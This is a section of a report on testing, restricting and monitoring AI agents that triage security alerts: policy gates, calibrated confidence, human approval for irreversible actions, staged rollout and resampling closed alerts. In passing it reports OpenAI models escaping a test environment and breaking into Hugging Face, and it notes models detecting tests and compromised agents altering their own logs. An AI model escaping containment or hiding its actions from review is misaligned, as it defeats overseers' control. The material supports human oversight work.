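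### Perfect scores in product evaluations

Commercial security products can earn perfect test scores and still miss attacks at a particular site. MITRE, an American non-profit, tests these products by imitating known attackers. It says its 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that uses social engineering and exploits cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. That round was the first to include attacks within cloud infrastructure.

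SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* reports that eleven companies took part and several boasted of 100% detection. Sophos, for example, advertises that it raised useful alerts for every sub-step in both scenarios, and notes on the same page that MITRE does not rank or rate participants.

The sub-steps are not independent cases, for the same reason that alerts from one attack are not. If the team counts attackers instead, a perfect score is two out of two, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. That calculation also assumes the two groups are a random sample of the attackers a site will face, but MITRE chose them deliberately.

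A customer's network also differs from the test network. It may lack a log that the product used in testing, or have an exception that suppresses the alert. A detection score also doesn't show how many harmless alerts would take up analysts' time. In Canale's simulation, signatures had high recall, but false alarms made them useless.

Vendors also choose whether to take part in MITRE's evaluations. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne among the notable absences and suggests that some vendors prioritized their own product work. Forrester also says MITRE made the test network more realistic in this round. A buyer can still use the results to rule out products that fail at something basic and to find attack steps worth trying on its own network.

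### Official guidance in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to publish guidance on how to run and interpret such tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft that sets out voluntary practices for making benchmark results valid, transparent and reproducible.

A companion publication, AI 800-3, is more useful for the statistics in this section. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from what NIST calls generalised accuracy, which matters to an operator because the agent will face new alerts. NIST estimates generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, which can give each question its own level of difficulty, so ten runs on one hard question don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. NIST demonstrated the method with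 22 language models on three general benchmarks, none of them about security operations.

In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for designing tests of AI systems, including agents, around a particular use. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, which should reduce the risk of leaked answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will initially cover models that interpret images and text. The launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A SOC testing an agent with live tools should therefore limit what the agent can reach during the test as well as afterwards.

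Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. The network's July guidance, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover adversarial testing or the problems specific to testing agents. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues, among other sources, for more on agents. Rabanser and colleagues had already submitted their measures to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A SOC can take its statistical methods from the official guidance, but it will have to look elsewhere for help with testers who adapt their attacks, and set its own limit on missed attacks.

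## Limiting and monitoring AI in operation

A triage agent that passes every test can still miss attacks once it is in use. Operators therefore need limits that keep those misses from doing much harm, and ways to find the misses that nobody reports.

### A policy gate around the model

Because a policy gate is outside the model, a persuasive but wrong answer can't change it. Canale's complete pipeline, the recommended system mentioned in earlier sections, applies three rules to each alert:

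1. A rare and severe signal, such as a program breaking out of the isolated container it runs in, goes straight to an analyst.
2. An alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to an analyst, and the system never asks the model about it.
3. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. It may close one only if it calls the alert harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Otherwise the alert goes to an analyst.

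In three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The first two rules sent 102 of the 127 to analysts regardless of the model's output. The model passed on all of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The gate's main benefit is to limit how many attacks the model can lose. Even if Gemini 4 had closed every alert it saw, analysts would still have received 80% of the detected attacks. The result for the other 25 attacks is much less certain because, by the rule of three, that is too few to rule out a true loss rate of about 12%. On three new simulated periods, generated after Canale had settled the design, the model lost four of the 128 attacks that the detectors found.

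Canale also replayed the model's recorded answers with parts of the design removed. Without the limits on risk and confidence, Gemini 4 would have missed four of the first 127 attacks. The limits overrode 72 of its closures and added only 2.5 false alarms a day. Checking the risk score before calling the model rather than afterwards changed no decisions but cut the number of calls by 19%.

The gate relies on the risk score, so it does not help against an attack that the detectors rate as low-risk. New kinds of attack are more likely to get a low rating. Two of the four attacks lost in the new periods were of types that Canale had written after tuning the rules.

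### When stated confidence means nothing

The third rule relies on a confidence score that the model writes in its answer. Canale's small Qwen model always writes 0.9, so the rule can't restrain it. With one version of this model in Gemini's place, the pipeline lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model. Another version, which had gone through a second round of supervised training, also stated 0.9 but lost none because it closed far fewer alerts.

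Gemini's confidence varies, but it is a poor guide to what is true. The two Gemini models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, and always answering 50% would also score 0.25.

It would be better to calculate confidence outside the model's text. Before the model writes "benign", the software running it assigns that word a probability. A team can record this probability for held-out alerts with known answers, group the alerts by probability, and count how many in each group were harmless. If 97% of the alerts in the 99% group were harmless, the gate should treat 99% as 97%. Canale proposes calibrating confidence on held-out alerts but did not test it. Some hosted models are served without these probabilities, and drift can make the correction wrong.

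A limit of 0.9 may also be too low, even for a well-calibrated model, because it lets the model close an alert that has a 10% chance of being an attack. By the cost rule used earlier, that makes sense only if a missed attack costs no more than nine times as much as a needless investigation, a ratio few security managers would accept.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, set the threshold for escalating a security alert according to how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, their system escalates any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. They report that this reduced total errors, weighted this way, by orders of magnitude in a simulation on recorded network traffic, with no analysts involved. But the systems they compared it with used uncalibrated probabilities and escalated alerts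 only above 50% or 70%, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of calibration from that of a lower threshold.

### Grading actions by how easily people can undo them

Confidence limits should vary by action, because some mistakes are much easier to reverse than others. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advise operators to classify an AI agent's actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. The operator or designer, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

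A SOC might grade actions like this:

| Action | What it takes to undo | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs or add a note | Nothing | Agent |
| Hold an email for an hour | Automatic release | Agent, with a later check |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | A few minutes, though its user loses working time | Agent, above a strict threshold and up to an hourly limit |
| Isolate a shared server or lock an administrator's account | A few minutes, but the outage may already have spread | A person |
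| Wipe a disk or delete logs | Often impossible | A person, after checking for a backup |

The hourly limit matters because a fault, or an attacker who has learned what triggers isolation, could otherwise disconnect hundreds of laptops at once.

Closing an alert is hard to place in this table. Anyone can reopen the alert with a click, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong, so in practice closing it is reversible only if the SOC checks closed alerts.

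The joint guidance suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they run on the same model. In the directory-enumeration case described earlier, two checking agents agreed with a wrong closure.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that drafts reports for analysts could meet that standard, but one that closes security alerts without review probably could not.

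### Lessons from the CrowdStrike outage

Security software can do widespread harm even when no attacker is involved. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

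This was not an AI decision. CrowdStrike's later analysis found that a bug in its own checking program had let the faulty file through. The company then sent the file to customers everywhere at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, which took days in some organisations. A rollback plan therefore has to cover reversing the effects of a bad change as well as withdrawing it.

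If the update had gone first to 1% of those machines, it would have crashed about 85,000, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. The company has since introduced staged releases. A SOC can likewise try a new model, new instructions or a new tool on a small share of alerts first, and keep the old version ready. The joint guidance similarly recommends giving agents more independence in stages, and taking it away after failures.

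Staged release works well against crashes because everyone notices them, but it works badly against missed attacks. In the example SOC, with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, a new version given 1% of the alerts would receive a real one about every ten days. It could miss every attack and still pass a week's trial without anyone noticing.

### Rechecking closed alerts

Official guidance doesn't yet explain how to find such misses. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what to do once monitoring revealed a problem, or how human review could keep up as use grew. The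 report describes these gaps well but doesn't set out a procedure for filling them.

The most direct way to check for missed attacks is to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose a SOC closes 10,000 alerts a day and one in 1,000 is a real attack. A reviewer who checks 100 of these a day and recognises every attack will find about one every ten days. At five minutes per alert, the review takes more than eight hours a day, which is full-time work for one analyst.

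One in 1,000 is a very poor result for a SOC where only one alert in 1,000 is real, because an agent that closed alerts at random would do just as well. With the better system in the earlier example, the same analyst would find a miss only about twice a year.

Changes in the miss rate are hard to detect when the reviewer finds so few misses. At one in 1,000, the reviewer finds an average of three in 30 days. If the miss rate doubled, the average would rise to six, but even at the original rate, about 8% of months would have six or more.

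Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on risky alerts. The evidence on triage agents suggests warning signs such as searches that returned nothing, text an attacker could have written, and verdicts that change between runs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 closed alerts have such signs, and these 500 include six of the ten real attacks. The table shows how many misses a reviewer would find on average in 100 days.

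| Alerts reviewed each day | Misses found among the 500 risky alerts | Misses found among the other 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 6 | 4 |
| 50 risky and 50 others | 60 | 2 |
| 80 risky and 20 others | 96 | 1 |

The last plan finds almost ten times as many misses as random sampling for the same amount of work. But it finds far fewer of the misses that had no warning signs. The SOC may most need to know about these, because a new kind of attack might not match any of the signs on the list. Some random sampling is therefore worth keeping, even though it finds fewer misses overall.

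A team that samples this way also has to correct its estimate of the miss rate. In the last plan, the reviewer checks 80 of the 500 risky alerts, so each miss found there represents about six misses (500/80). The reviewer checks only 20 of the other 9,500 alerts, so each miss found there represents 475. Without this correction, the team would conclude that about 1% of closed alerts were attacks, ten times the true figure.

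Reviewers should not see the agent's verdict, for the reasons found in the Microsoft trial. But if their queue contains only alerts the agent closed, they already know the verdict. Mixing in some alerts that the agent escalated would solve this problem.

### Planted attacks, closure rates and repeated tests

A team can measure misses much faster by planting attacks, because it knows how many it planted. If a SOC stages five different attacks a week and the agent catches all 60 in twelve weeks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5%.

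Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is testing them, so planted attacks should look as much like real ones as possible. One person needs to know about each exercise, so that nobody shuts down a server in response to it.

Canale suggests replaying simulated attacks every night as a regression test, to check that recent changes have not broken something that used to work. On a fresh simulated period, every main measure stayed within three standard deviations of its reference value. A larger change would justify an investigation, though a modest decline may go unnoticed within that range.

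Alert and closure rates are easier to track because the SOC already has the data. Canale recommends watching how many alerts a detector raises, because that number can change sharply while the detector's AUC hardly changes. A sudden change in an agent's closure rate can reveal a broken tool or an unannounced update on the day it happens.

The total number of closed alerts can't reveal a few misses, though. Suppose an agent normally closes 9,500 of 10,000 alerts a day, and ten of the 10,000 are real attacks. Even if alerts were independent, chance would often move the total by 20 or more from one day to the next. If the agent began closing all ten real alerts, the total would rise by at most ten. Closure rates for each detection rule are more useful. If the agent usually escalates half of the alerts from one rule and suddenly closes all of them, someone should find out why.

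The fixed test set suggested earlier can show what a model update has changed. Suppose a SOC keeps 200 test cases, and about four verdicts normally change when the same model judges them again. If 15 change after an update, the update is almost certainly responsible. The team should first look at cases that have moved from "escalate" to "close". Running the test set every night would also catch unannounced updates.

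A change to the instructions needs the same test. In the university SOC studied by Banstola and colleagues, analysts could edit the agent's instructions, and they kept several named versions that suited their habits. This made the agent more useful to them, but each version could make different mistakes, so testing only the standard version might miss some of them.

Finally, a SOC can learn from attacks discovered by other means. Investigators can search the closed alerts for the accounts, machines and addresses involved, then work out whether the agent handled an alert from the attack, what evidence it had and why it closed the alert. These reviews provide the best evidence of real misses, but they leave out attacks that nobody has discovered.

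Tracing an incident this way requires keeping detailed records for long enough. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 IBM report that put the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. A SOC that deletes its triage records after 90 days would often have none left to examine. The records should include the evidence, the model version and the instructions, as well as the verdict. The joint guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that a faulty or compromised agent can't alter the record of its own actions.

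### What working security teams do

Few teams seem to do most of this. Only a quarter of practitioners in the SANS survey said their organisation tracks recall. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* quotes Bromiley as saying that most teams "aren't instrumented" to learn how far to trust AI. He recommends running a system in parallel with existing work long enough to see where it drifts, and checking its output in proportion to the harm a mistake could do.

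At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of tools that could read data but not change anything, so a failed investigation wasted time without damaging a system. The software reported any run that took too long as a failure, and analysts made the final decision on every alert.

Even with these limits, the analysts who used the agent most spent an estimated 30–50% less time on each alert, although the comparison relies on their own estimates of how long manual work took. They reused the agent's output in more than 90% of the cases where they ran it, which shows they found it useful, but people also reuse wrong answers. Development was slow. Two researchers worked in the SOC as analysts during the 14-month study, and the other analysts used the agent only in the last four months.

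Other teams let software close alerts. Wei and colleagues describe AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past decisions, closes harmless alerts automatically and reportedly misses few real ones. If misses were measured against the analysts' decisions, that result doesn't count attacks the analysts also missed.

*I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a 2026 opinion piece in Help Net Security promoting the security vendor Exaforce, describes customers who expand an agent's authority gradually. At first, an analyst must approve the agent's recommendations. Customers then let it act alone on types of alert where it has a good record. One customer, Invisible Technologies, reportedly cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees. These are the vendor's own figures, and the article doesn't give the number of attacks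 missed.

### Attackers who move faster than reviewers

The best argument for more autonomy is that some attackers now move faster than people can review alerts. Bromiley told Help Net Security about an attacker who went from exploring a network to spreading through it within minutes. The attacker's scripts looked AI-generated, though Bromiley's team had no proof. A SOC that takes half an hour to approve isolating a system would be too late to stop such an attack from spreading.

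The Capita case also supports acting faster. Automatically isolating the laptop in the first few minutes would probably have helped, because the attacker did not log on with a powerful account until hours later.

Canale simulated two ways of handling alerts from one period containing 73 attacks. In one, simulated people reviewed every alert. In the other, the system isolated the affected machine or account when the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts that the model classified as harmless, and sent the rest to the simulated people.

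| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| Automatic response | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

Automatic response was three times as fast but contained only about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. The model also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer's emergency work. Raising the confidence limit to 95% only reduced this to 1.3 mistakes in 14 actions a day.

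Automatically isolating machines and automatically closing alerts need separate judgements. Isolating a machine quickly can stop an intruder, and its user will soon complain if the decision was wrong. Neither is true of closing an alert. A SOC could let the agent isolate ordinary laptops when it is confident of an attack, but still have people check its "harmless" verdicts. Canale did not test this combination, but it should keep much of the speed without the losses from wrong closures.

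Letting a model close alerts can slow detection. In one simulated period, Canale's complete pipeline took a median of 11 seconds to detect attacks without a model and 95 seconds with Gemini 4. The model took only about seven seconds per alert, so the most likely explanation is that it closed the first alert from some attacks and analysts had to wait for a later one.

Automatic closure does help indirectly by clearing the queue. Reading 10,000 alerts a day at five minutes each would take more than 100 analysts. Most SOCs can't hire that many, so the realistic alternative to an agent that misses attacks may be leaving many alerts unread. Instead of closing apparently harmless alerts, the agent could move them to the back of the queue. Analysts would reach the likely attacks just as quickly and could still read the others when they had time.

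A record of correct closures is almost no evidence about whether an agent misses attacks. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a program that closed every alert unread would have a 37% chance of getting its first 1,000 right. Vendors reasonably suggest giving an agent more authority as its record improves, but the SOC should base that decision on how many planted attacks the agent caught, and make it separately for each type of alert.
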